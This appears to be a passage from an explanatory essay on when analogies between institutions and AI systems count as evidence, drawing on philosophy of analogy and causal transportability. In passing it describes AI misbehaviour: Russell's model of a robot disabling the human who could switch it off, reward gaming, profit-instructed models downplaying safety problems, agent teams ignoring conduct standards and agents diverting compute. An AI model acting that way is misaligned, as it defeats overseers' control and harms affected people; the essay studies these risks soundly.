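# When Analogies from Human Institutions Count as Evidence about AI Systems

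## What is claimed when an AI system is compared to a firm or a state

An institutional analogy is an argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will behave in some way because a human institution, such as a company, a bureaucracy or a state, behaves that way. Such arguments are common in writing on AI safety because nobody has yet observed an AI system with the power of a large company or a government, whereas companies and governments have long, documented histories. However, writers draw opposite conclusions from those histories.

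Most of the alarming conclusions come from comparing AI systems to corporations. In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk given in December 2017, the science fiction writer Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. Whatever a company makes, it has to bring in revenue, or it goes bust or a bigger company swallows it. Stross compared this need for revenue to the goal of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that exists only to make paperclips and ends up trying to turn all the metal in the solar system into them. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, took up the comparison and gave examples, including drug companies that peddle opioids and fossil fuel companies that deny climate change.

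The reassuring conclusions start from institutions that do roughly what society asks of them. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has a short goal, maximum employment and stable prices, and pursues it within the law. If an institution that powerful can do this, perhaps a powerful AI system can too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument about institutions in general in a 2019 exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that societies already use laws to correct the aims of corporations and governments, and that machines will be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly.

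Yet the person who gave the Federal Reserve example drew the opposite lesson from it. Commenting on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, an online essay by Raymond Douglas, they praised the bank's conduct to argue that an AI system with the same powers would probably behave much worse. So two people can agree entirely about an institution and still disagree about what it implies for AI.

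### Source, target, mechanism and alignment

The source of an analogy is the case an argument starts from, and the target is the case it reaches. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, note that the source is typically more familiar, as when a teacher explains an electric circuit by comparing it to plumbing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of the argument as follows: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In the alarming argument, the source is the corporation, the known resemblance is the pursuit of a goal, and the further feature is harm to people who stand in the way.

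In an institutional analogy proper, the institution is the source and the AI system is the target, but some comparisons run the other way. In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) reasoned from machine learning to the economy. Programs that learn from a broad objective have done better at tasks such as translation than programs that follow hand-written rules. LaCroix and Bengio inferred that governments might likewise get better conduct from companies with broad principles than with detailed regulations. This is a claim about companies, so evidence about companies would have to settle it. Stross's talk includes comparisons in both directions. He first asks what we can learn about AI from the history of companies, then uses the paperclip machine to explain companies.

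A mechanism is the chain of causes by which a condition produces an outcome. The corporation in Stross's account has a fairly clear one. Companies that fail to bring in money disappear, so those that remain put money first. Two things can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Stross's example is a Boeing 737 and a seagull, which both fly. Studying the maintenance records of airliners would do little to explain why seagulls crash.

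Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, though some writers use the word more broadly. LaCroix and Bengio call a system aligned if it reliably implements human values, and Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct goals for AI systems from social ones. Whether a harmful corporation counts as misaligned depends on which sense is meant. An oil company that misleads the public to protect its profits may be doing just what its shareholders want. In the narrow sense it is well aligned, and it does harm because it serves its shareholders' goal. An AI system that resembled such a company would be dangerous even though it obeyed its owners. This is a different problem from an AI system escaping its owners' control, and it calls for different remedies.

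### Illustrating, suggesting and supporting

People put analogies to three uses, and only one of them asks the institution to serve as evidence.

An analogy can illustrate a point already argued on other grounds. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot maximizes its expected reward by pressing the button as part of its plan, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio then summed up Russell's broader worry, that a powerful AI could exploit the gap between the goal people gave it and the goal they meant, by comparing it to powerful corporations that act legally but immorally. The comparison helps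 readers picture the danger, but Russell's calculation does not depend on any facts about corporations. Anyone who doubts that it applies to real machines should question the model's assumptions.

An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds in 1934 when he noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it, and from then on the case for the drug rested on the tests. Similarly, one might expect a group of well-behaved AI agents to keep each other honest by discussing and reviewing their work, as good colleagues do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less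 aligned than individual agents*, tested that expectation experimentally and found the opposite, but the expectation was still useful because it helped them decide what to measure.

An analogy that suggests what to look for also makes people less likely to look for other things. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and looked for the patterns of a vibrating string or fork in the light that atoms give off, but the correct explanation came only with quantum theory.

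Finally, a writer can offer the analogy as support for a conclusion, treating the institution's behaviour as a reason to expect the same behaviour from AI. LeCun does this, since the record of laws restraining corporations and governments is one of the main grounds for his confidence. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) holds that the concerns behind AI alignment are closely related, and "at times identical", to those the law has handled for centuries, and recommends legal solutions as a model for AI to follow. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) calls the governing of self-interested people "the analogous challenge" and proposes the same response, building institutions. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* is a more guarded essay on the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who may have other interests.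 It states that economists' models can help to judge stories about AI risk if they capture the relevant aspects of those stories.

Only this last use, as evidence for a conclusion, requires testing whether the source is a good guide to the target. An illustration needs to be clear, and a suggestion needs to be worth checking. How strong the evidence must be depends on the conclusion. Darwin claimed only that comparing natural selection with the work of breeders made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". An argument for giving an AI system the powers of a central bank needs much stronger evidence.

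A quick way to tell the uses apart is to remove the institution from the argument and see what is left. Writers do not always make this easy. Douglas's essay remarked that people are "less than perfect" at making institutions corrigible (open to correction). The commenter took this as evidence that institutions are harder to align than AI systems, and cited the Federal Reserve to rebut it. Douglas replied that the remark had only pointed out that institutions pose similar problems, and had not compared how difficult they are. The commenter then conceded having answered a position that Douglas did not hold. O'Reilly's essay is ambiguous in another way. It concedes that the corporation analogy may seem far-fetched, says that it should give the reader pause anyway, and then draws recommendations from it. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) is more careful.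 It grants that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers and will be alike in some ways, but warns against taking the comparison too far.

### How developers train a language model

Whether an AI system shares a mechanism with an institution depends partly on how the system came to behave as it does. Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers that take in text and give a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers start with random numbers and a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. A training program compares the network's predictions with the words that follow in the text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make those words more probable. After enough training, the network can continue almost any kind of writing, including office memos, codes of conduct and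 confessions of fraud. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says it trained its Fable 5 model on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is usually text written by other AI models.

A model trained only to predict text imitates it, so developers add a stage that rewards preferred behaviour. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and build those preferences into the model. Typically, a second network learns to predict people's choices, and its score becomes the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also take the preferences from a written document of principles or, for work such as programming, reward answers that pass an automatic check. In each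 case the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the developers' real goal, and a model may learn to score well without serving that goal. Hadfield, an economist who studies how societies decide what is acceptable, thinks the whole approach misses something, because human values are a changing product of institutions and nobody can simply copy them from people's minds or from documents.

A model learns from a great deal of text about how people in institutions behave, so it could pick up their habits, and analogies to institutions could hold for that reason. But nobody pays a model a salary, and it has no career to lose, which is a reason to distrust those analogies.

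### A model, a team or a company

"An AI system" can mean at least three things, and an analogy that fits one of them may fail for the others.

The simplest AI system to compare to a firm or a state is a single model that answers a request or carries out a task alone. It has no departments, internal rivals or chain of command, so an argument that depends on those features of a company does not apply to it.

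An AI team consists of several AI agents, each with its own role and context (the text available to it). Shen and colleagues study teams whose members also communicate and work towards a common goal. Such teams are in use, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Like a company, a team has a division of labour, and one member may lack information that another has. But its members can be copies of one model, unlike a company's employees.

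The remaining target is a human institution that uses AI, and here the comparison stops being an analogy. A bank that uses AI is still a bank, with owners, regulators and staff, and the question is what the AI changes. O'Reilly's essay moves from analogy to this kind of claim without marking the change. It begins by saying that corporations resemble dangerous AI systems, but its first lesson is that AI systems will inherit corporate objectives because corporations own them. The second claim may well be true, but its support comes from the ownership, not the resemblance. The target can also be the company that builds a model. A January 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason (2026), objected that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, and called the arrangement "enlightened absolutism". The post compares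 Anthropic, not Claude, to an unchecked monarch, so its objection would stand even if Claude followed the document perfectly.

Consider the sentence "AI will put profit before safety, as corporations do." It turns into three different claims:

- **Single model:** A language model with instructions to maximise a company's profit will treat a safety problem as less serious than it would without those instructions.
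- **AI team:** Several agents with separate roles will produce a more profitable and less safe plan than one agent working alone.
- **Institution using AI:** A company that hands decisions to AI will put profit before safety more often than it did when people made them.

An experiment can test the claim about a single model without appeal to corporate history. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), eight models each play a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer and review company documents that contain an ambiguous sign of a safety or compliance problem. The model rates how serious the problem is and recommends whether to escalate it. The documents and company policies stay the same throughout, but one paragraph of the instructions changes. Some runs omit it, some use it to make profit the primary objective, and others use a more balanced version. The profit motive comes only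 from this text. No shareholder or rival company puts pressure on the model, so the mechanism Stross described is absent, and if the models play down the problem, the cause must lie in how they respond to instructions.

Testing the claim about teams requires comparing a group with an individual. Shen and colleagues did this on 12 tasks for an AI consultancy and an AI software team. They found that teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's published standards of conduct less closely. The transcripts suggested that agents working on a narrow part of the problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole. If that is right, the useful source for the analogy is a company's division of labour, which charities and armies also have, rather than its pursuit of profit.

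For a company that uses AI, the danger may even be that the AI serves profit too poorly, rather than too well. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. The diversion raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone. Market prices counteract it, because the remaining useful capacity becomes more valuable in production as the agents divert more. Pinter's central estimates put diversion at a relatively low level for now, but they rest on values that AI models gave as plausible, so they show what the economic model implies and are not measurements. A long record of companies that did harm by serving profit too well would give no warning of harm from AI that fails to serve it.

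## What separates a good argument from analogy from a bad one

A bad argument from analogy can have the same form as a good one. In both, the source and the target share some features, P, and the source has a further feature, Q, so the target plausibly has Q too. One bad argument of this form is that a large neural network will react slowly because large bureaucracies do, since their messages pass through many layers of officials. The similarity goes beyond size, because the neural network behind a language model also does its arithmetic in layers, each working on the numbers that the previous layer produced. But the conclusion is false, at least if "slowly" means what it means for a bureaucracy, because a ministry may take weeks to answer a letter, while a language model with dozens of layers usually begins its answer within seconds.

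The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for each case. The names for the rows come from the economist John Maynard Keynes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

| | Large bureaucracy (source) | Large neural network (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Has a great many parts | Has a great many parts |
| Positive analogy | Passes messages through many layers | Passes numbers through many layers |
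| Negative analogy | Messages wait at each layer until an official has time for them | Each layer starts almost as soon as the previous one finishes |
| Neutral analogy | Keeps some procedures after they have stopped being useful | May or may not do anything similar |
| Conclusion | Reacts slowly | Reacts slowly? |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, including the argument's conclusion until someone checks it.

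Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations, and the connections within a column vertical relations. One horizontal relation is that both cases have many layers, and one vertical relation is that waiting at each layer makes the bureaucracy slow. In most theories of analogy, an argument's strength depends on its horizontal relations, and this causes most of the theories' problems.

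### Why counting similarities fails

Counting shared properties is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because nobody has a fixed list of properties to count. John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. But a supporter of the bureaucracy argument can raise the proportion by adding that bureaucracies and AI systems both handle text, use electricity and cost a lot of money, and a critic can lower it by adding that only bureaucracies have canteens and pension schemes.

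The same amount of similarity can support one conclusion and not another, so agreeing on a list of similarities would not help much. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell give the example of someone who has examined a single red robin. If its legs are longer than its beak, the next robin's legs probably are too. But if it has a scratch on its beak, there is no reason to expect a scratch on the next one, even though the two birds are equally alike in both inferences.

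Some similarities give no support to an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. In both cases, each thing has the relation to itself, if A has it to B then B has it to A, and if A has it to B and B has it to C, then A has it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that line segments of the same length do. A rule that counts every similarity as some support would therefore be wrong about this argument.

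The word "large" in the bureaucracy argument is just as useless. It refers to the number of staff in the bureaucracy and to the number of adjustable values in the AI system. More importantly, size does not make the bureaucracy slow. An ambulance service with thousands of staff can react in minutes because its crews do not need a ministry's approval to set off, while a committee of five that meets twice a year is slow. Deleting "large" from both halves of the argument would leave the explanation of the delay unchanged.

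"Layers" looks more promising, since layers are part of the explanation. But to find out whether they make the network slow too, we have to look at what happens in a layer, which a count of similarities leaves out.

### Carrying over the cause

Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy in science:

- **Material analogy:** The source and target must share some observable features, and not only an abstract form.
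- **Causal condition:** The shared features must be causally connected to Q in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target.
- **No essential difference:** The source's essential properties and causal relations must not be among the known differences.

These requirements rule out both of the bad arguments above. Having the same colour as another swan involves no causal connection that could carry over to line segments. In the bureaucracy, the delay depends on waiting for a busy official, which is one of the known differences between the cases, so the argument fails even though both have layers.

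Yet the requirements also rule out some good arguments. Norton (2021) objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that a strict demand for observable similarities would undervalue the very productive analogy between gravity and electrostatic force, which rests on laws of the same mathematical form. The causal condition also has exceptions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin suggested that it would attract lightning. Nobody knew of a causal connection between those twelve features and the attraction to points, but they occurred together so regularly that his suggestion was reasonable.

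Hesse explained "essential" only as having a close causal connection to the known similarities, but what is essential depends on the conclusion. The fact that officials draw a salary is essential to an argument about why they work hard, but irrelevant to one about how many desks a letter crosses. So a critic cannot reject every comparison between institutions and AI systems by pointing to one deep difference, such as the fact that people are conscious, without showing that it matters to each conclusion.

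An argument from analogy can also rest on a causal connection and still lead to a false conclusion. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves also need a medium, which they called the ether. As Norton points out, a warning to avoid weak analogies would hardly have helped them, because this one seemed strong until later discoveries undermined it. People can use a standard for good arguments from analogy to identify conclusions that deserve attention, but meeting the standard does not guarantee that a conclusion is true.

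### Why matching the structure is not enough

Structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, also focuses on comparison but counts only similarities of structure. Bach's *Analogical Cognition* explains the theory by distinguishing three kinds of information. An attribute, such as being red, belongs to a single thing. A relation, such as being above, links at least two things. A higher-order relation, such as causing, links other relations. People who compare "salmon eat minnows" with "humans eat salmon" match the salmon in the first sentence with the humans in the second, because both do the eating, and ignore that salmon appear in both sentences.

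People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, a preference that Gentner called systematicity. When they compare an atom with the solar system, they carry over the idea that one body revolves around another because of an attraction between them. They drop the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets because it doesn't help explain the revolving. In the original version of her theory, Gentner also used systematicity to measure how good an analogy is.

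By that measure, the bureaucracy argument does quite well. In both cases, the first layer takes in an input, each later layer works on the previous layer's output, the order of the layers matters, and the last layer produces the response. The match includes relations between relations, since each layer's work causes the next layer to act. These similarities are real, but the conclusion is still false because the shared structure does not include how long each step takes.

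The weaker of two arguments can even have the greater systematicity. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, but it was probably warmer about 3.5 billion years ago. Antarctica therefore has more in common with present-day Mars, and by the standard of fuller match, the argument for life today would be stronger than the argument for life in the past. But freezing temperatures hinder life, and the microbes in Antarctica survive despite them, so the shared cold makes present-day Mars a worse candidate.

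Before we count a feature shared by an institution and an AI system in favour of a conclusion, we need to know whether it helped or hindered the institution's outcome. Suppose a hospital has an excellent safety record although its staff work under severe time pressure. An AI system that also works under time pressure resembles the hospital more closely than one that does not, but this resemblance is no reason to expect it to be safer.

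Gentner's more recent account, *Analogy* (2025), treats evaluation as a separate step after the matching. The inferences must fit the structure, must not contradict what people already know about the target, and sometimes must be relevant to a goal. The bureaucracy argument fails at this step because anyone who has used a language model knows how fast it answers. The check is least useful where people most need an analogy, as with superintelligent AI, because nobody has experience of such a system to check claims against.

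Psychological research suggests why weak institutional analogies persuade people. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge an analogy to be sounder when the things compared share systematic structure. But people tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a scenario that was analogous to one in a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. If writers on AI search their memories in the same way, they may think of corporations because corporations and AI systems are both big, powerful and impersonal, whether or not they work alike. However, surface similarity often accompanies deeper similarity, and experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share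 only the deeper kind.

### Critical disanalogies

In the philosopher Paul Bartha's articulation model, whoever offers an analogy must first articulate, or spell out, why the source has the feature in question. A good argument must then meet two requirements. The first, *prior association*, is that the source must have a clear connection between the features it shares with the target and the further feature, Q. This connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so the model covers Franklin's argument about lightning. The second, *potential for generalization*, is that there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

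Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, turns these requirements into a procedure:

1. List the critical factors, which are the features of the source that play an essential part in the connection to Q.
2. Identify what would correspond to each factor in the target.
3. Check that at least one of those counterparts is known to exist. Bartha calls this condition *overlap*.
4. Check that none of them is known to be missing.

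A critical disanalogy is a critical factor whose counterpart is known to be missing in the target. For an institutional analogy, it is a difference in something that the institution's mechanism depends on. One critical disanalogy is enough to defeat an argument, however many similarities remain. (Researchers who study cause and effect mark suspected differences of this kind on a causal graph called a selection diagram.)

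Bartha illustrates the method by asking whether a fact about rectangles has a counterpart for boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To prove this, let the sides be x and y. A fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the two sides equal. The critical factors are the elements used in this proof, namely the formulas for perimeter and area, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem for finding the largest value of a function.

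Each of these has a counterpart for a box with sides x, y and z. If the total length of the edges is fixed, x + y + z is a constant, c. The volume has a formula too, and there is a similar theorem for functions of two variables. So it is reasonable to guess, before working it out, that the cube has the largest volume. The guess is correct, since the volume xy(c − x − y) is largest when all three sides equal c/3. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways, including their number of dimensions, but none of those differences removes anything the proof needs.

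In a bureaucracy, a message must pass through several layers before anyone acts on it, and at each layer it waits until an official has time to read it and make a decision. The layers work one after another, so the waits add up. The critical factors in the delay are the sequential layers and the wait at each one, not the bureaucracy's size. A neural network also has several layers that work one after another, but nothing in it waits for a busy official. Because waiting accounts for most of the bureaucracy's delay, this difference is a critical disanalogy, and the argument fails.

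Spelling out the mechanism also shows where the analogy would work better. If a team of AI agents must get approval from several human managers in turn before it acts, its requests will wait for busy people just as letters in a ministry do, and the bureaucracy becomes a useful guide to the delays. Those delays still have little to do with the number of parameters in the agents' networks.

Bartha's procedure is deliberately lenient. An argument fails only if a counterpart is *known* to be missing from the target, so a factor that nobody has investigated there does no damage. This makes sense for deciding which ideas to investigate, and an argument that passes shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating, not that it is probably true. But it also means that an argument about an AI system can pass because people know so little about the system. Norton's summary of the model includes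 a further stage for assessing how strong the connection in the source is, how many of its factors are known to be present in the target, and whether other analogies support the same conclusion.

Bartha argues that a conclusion that passes these checks is worth taking seriously. He imagines a biologist who, before anyone had looked for microbes in the lakes of Antarctica, knew as much about those lakes as we know about ancient Mars. Some of the conditions for life were present and others were uncertain. Microbes did turn up, so the biologist would have been wrong to dismiss the possibility. We are now in the same position with respect to ancient Mars, so we should not dismiss the possibility of life there either. The Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges that this defence may prove too much, because the model may be too vague or too permissive.

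### Rules and facts that license an analogy

Davies and Russell wanted something stronger, background knowledge that makes the conclusion of an analogy certain. In their example, Bob and John both own 1982 Mustangs with the same design and engine, in good condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's very probably is too, because make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine a car's value. They don't determine its colour, so it does not follow that Bob's car is red if John's is.

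They call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. In its simplest form, either everything with property P has property Q, or nothing with property P does. More generally, if F stands for the determining features and G for the feature they determine, whenever F(x) = F(y), G(x) = G(y). The rule does not give any car's value, so we still have to look at John's. This is an important advantage over the rule "every car of this kind is worth $3,500", which would give the value of Bob's car directly and make John's irrelevant.

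Determination rules work well for comparisons between similar AI systems. If the network, the computer, the software settings and the input determine how long an answer takes, then we can time one copy of a model to learn how long an identical copy would take under the same conditions. Such a rule is useless for comparing a ministry with a neural network, even if someone could write it down, because the two would have to match on everything that affects their speed, and they match on almost none of it. Even pharmacologists have no determination rule to apply when they test drugs on animals, because they don't know every factor that affects the result. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies proposed a statistical version called uniformity for cases where the connection is less than certain.

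Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Each time philosophers find a counterexample, they add another condition, and some part of the judgement still depends on intuition. Norton thinks Bartha's model has the same problem. It relies on explanations, predictions and correlations within the source, so a complete formal theory would also need criteria for when each of those is sound. Bartha accepts that the model is not a complete logic and says he never meant it to be one. This problem affects institutional analogies in practice, because people often disagree about why an institution behaves as it does. Two critics who explain a bank's failure differently will draw up different lists of critical factors.

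In Norton's own theory, a fact about the particular cases justifies each analogy. In 1610 Galileo reported seeing through a telescope that points of light appeared in the dark part of the moon, grew, and joined the advancing bright edge, just as sunrise on Earth lights the mountain tops before the plains. He concluded that the moon has mountains, and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. His argument relies on the fact that straight rays of sunlight make shadows on the moon in the same way as on Earth. Once he had accepted that fact, he needed only geometry to reach his conclusions. The Earth was only a convenient example. According to Norton, Galileo could equally have described a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

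In both a bureaucracy and a neural network, when something has to pass through several steps in order, the total time is the sum of the times spent waiting and working at each step. If a letter spends two days at each of a ministry's six layers, it takes twelve days to get through. If a network has 100 layers and each takes 0.2 milliseconds, a pass through it takes 20 milliseconds. The same fact leads to opposite conclusions about their speed because the times per step are so different. The bureaucracy also adds no evidence about the network's speed, because anyone can calculate that from the number of layers and the time each one takes.

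Bartha agrees that Norton's theory works for Galileo, where the science of optics supported the general fact independently of the analogy. But people often reason by analogy before they know of any such fact. In the art of the San people of southern Africa, certain images stand for religious ideas and hallucinations, and archaeologists have used this to interpret similar images in European caves that are at least 20,000 years old. "Humans use certain images to represent religious ideas" is too broad to support that interpretation, and nobody has a well-supported narrower statement. The nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks also had no independent evidence that the two behave alike, since they were still trying to find that out. Under Norton's theory, these arguments would either count as failures or be left out, and Bartha complains in the Stanford Encyclopedia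 that the theory therefore provides no useful criteria for most analogies.

The complaint comes from a rival theorist, but it fits many institutional analogies. The claim that a superintelligent AI will behave as corporations do is more like the cave painting analogy than the one about mountains on the moon, because nobody has established a general fact about powerful goal-seeking systems that covers both corporations and AI systems. By Norton's standard, that is a reason not to rely on the claim. Until someone does establish such a fact, a critic can still follow Bartha's procedure by asking what makes corporations behave as they do and looking for each of those causes in the AI system.

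## Carrying a causal finding from institutions to AI systems

Under Bartha's procedure, an argument from analogy either passes or fails, and a single critical disanalogy makes it fail. But an institution can do harm through several mechanisms, and an AI system may share only some of them. Suppose sales staff with a quota mislead customers partly because they fear dismissal and partly because the quota gives them a reason to close every sale. An AI sales agent has no job to lose, so it would be a mistake to expect it to mislead customers as often as the staff do. The staff's behavior is still relevant evidence, though, because a quota may also give the agent a reason to close every sale.

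The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method for working out how much of an effect carries over from one population to another. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers who discuss whether a finding will hold elsewhere mostly list "threats", things that could go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions under which it would hold. They suggest that listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly invites criticism. Their examples concern groups of people, so applying the method to AI systems stretches it, and it helps to see first how it works with people.

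### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A variable's value depends only on the variables with arrows into it and on background factors that the graph leaves out. One can draw the graph without knowing the exact form of that dependence. The missing arrows matter most, because leaving out an arrow from age to recovery, for example, means claiming that age makes no difference to recovery once the other causes are fixed.

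A graph lets us distinguish observing that a firm has a sales quota from imposing one. Some firms with quotas probably have ruthless managers, who set the quotas and also encourage staff to mislead customers. The probability of mis-selling (making sales by misleading customers) in firms that happen to have quotas is P(y | x), and it includes the influence of those managers. The probability if somebody imposed quotas on every firm is P(y | do(x)). To calculate it from a complete model, we delete the function that normally determines whether a firm has a quota, set the quota to "yes", and leave everything else unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into the quota, including the one from the managers. A randomised experiment does the same in practice, because a coin toss determines which firms get a quota.

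Most of what we know about companies comes from observation rather than experiments. An outcome that seems to be caused by quotas may therefore be caused by other features of the firms that use them. We have to check for this before asking whether the finding carries over to AI.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where researchers can observe people but cannot experiment on them. A variable, Z, is distributed differently in the two cities, and the right way to adjust for it depends on what Z is.

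Suppose Z is age, and New Yorkers are older. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, we can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and average these results using New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means we add up over all values of z. Suppose 60% of people under 50 recover with the treatment and 30% of older people do. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the recovery rate there is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, we should expect a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 in New York.

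Now suppose Z is language skill, which affects neither the treatment nor the outcome but goes with age, and that nobody recorded anyone's age. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply learn languages younger, the difference in skill is irrelevant. The overall result from Los Angeles applies in New York unchanged:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Averaging by skill would introduce an error here, because a New Yorker with a given level of skill is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level, and the treatment's effect depends on age. But if New Yorkers are older, and skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, the Los Angeles result does need adjusting. The records of treatment, skill and outcome can be identical in both situations, so telling them apart requires knowing why the cities differ in skill, which more data of the same kind will not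 reveal.

Finally, suppose Z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol, through which the treatment has part of its effect, and that the marker responds differently to the treatment in New York. Then the correct average uses the marker levels of New Yorkers who take the treatment:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

Here we must assume that no unmeasured factor affects both who takes the treatment and the level of the marker. Otherwise, marker levels among people who chose the treatment would not reliably indicate the levels it causes.

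Many institutional analogies resemble the cholesterol case. A quota leads to mis-selling through employees' fear of dismissal, much as a drug affects heart disease through cholesterol. An AI system may have nothing that plays the role of that fear.

### Selection diagrams and transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim record such doubts on a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra square node pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. They call these squares selection variables, but "difference nodes" describes them better. In the three examples, the node points at age, language skill and the marker, respectively.

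Leaving a node off a variable in a selection diagram assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in the source and the target. A node belongs wherever a difference might exist, so someone who knows nothing about the target has to put one on every variable, and the source is then no help. An analogy between a company and a little-understood AI system can therefore pass Bartha's more lenient test even when a selection diagram gives no grounds for carrying the finding over.

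A causal effect is *transportable* if we can compute its value in the target from observations of the source, experiments on the source, and observations of the target. Every set of functions that fits the diagram and the data must give the same value.

Pearl and Bareinboim's first theorem gives a test that also shows how to find the value. We write the effect in the target as P(y | do(x), s), where s means "in the target population", and try to rewrite it until no term contains both *do* and s. If we succeed, the effect is transportable. We can estimate terms with *do* but no s by experimenting on the source, and terms with s but no *do* by observing the target. A term with both would require an experiment on the target, which nobody has done.

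The permitted rewriting steps come from the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, restates. Roughly, we may drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome, treat an intervention as an observation if no hidden common cause is at work, and drop an intervention that cannot affect the outcome. The age example takes three steps:

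1. Split the effect by age, which gives Σ P(y | do(x), z, s) × P(z | do(x), s).
2. Drop s from the first factor. The cities differ only in their ages, so once we know someone's age, their city tells us nothing more about their recovery.
3. Drop do(x) from the second factor, because no treatment changes anyone's age.

This leaves Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | s), the formula for New York given earlier. The theorem does not give the sequence of steps, but *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) provides a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

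### A worked example: sales quotas

The following example and its numbers are invented. A group of firms randomly assigns salespeople to work with or without a quota (X). Some salespeople come to fear dismissal (Z), and some mislead customers (Y). The graph has arrows from the quota to fear, from fear to mis-selling, and directly from the quota to mis-selling, since even a salesperson with a secure job may mislead customers to reach a target.

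| Staff with a quota | Share of staff | Chance of misleading a customer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of dismissal | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Not afraid | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.26 |

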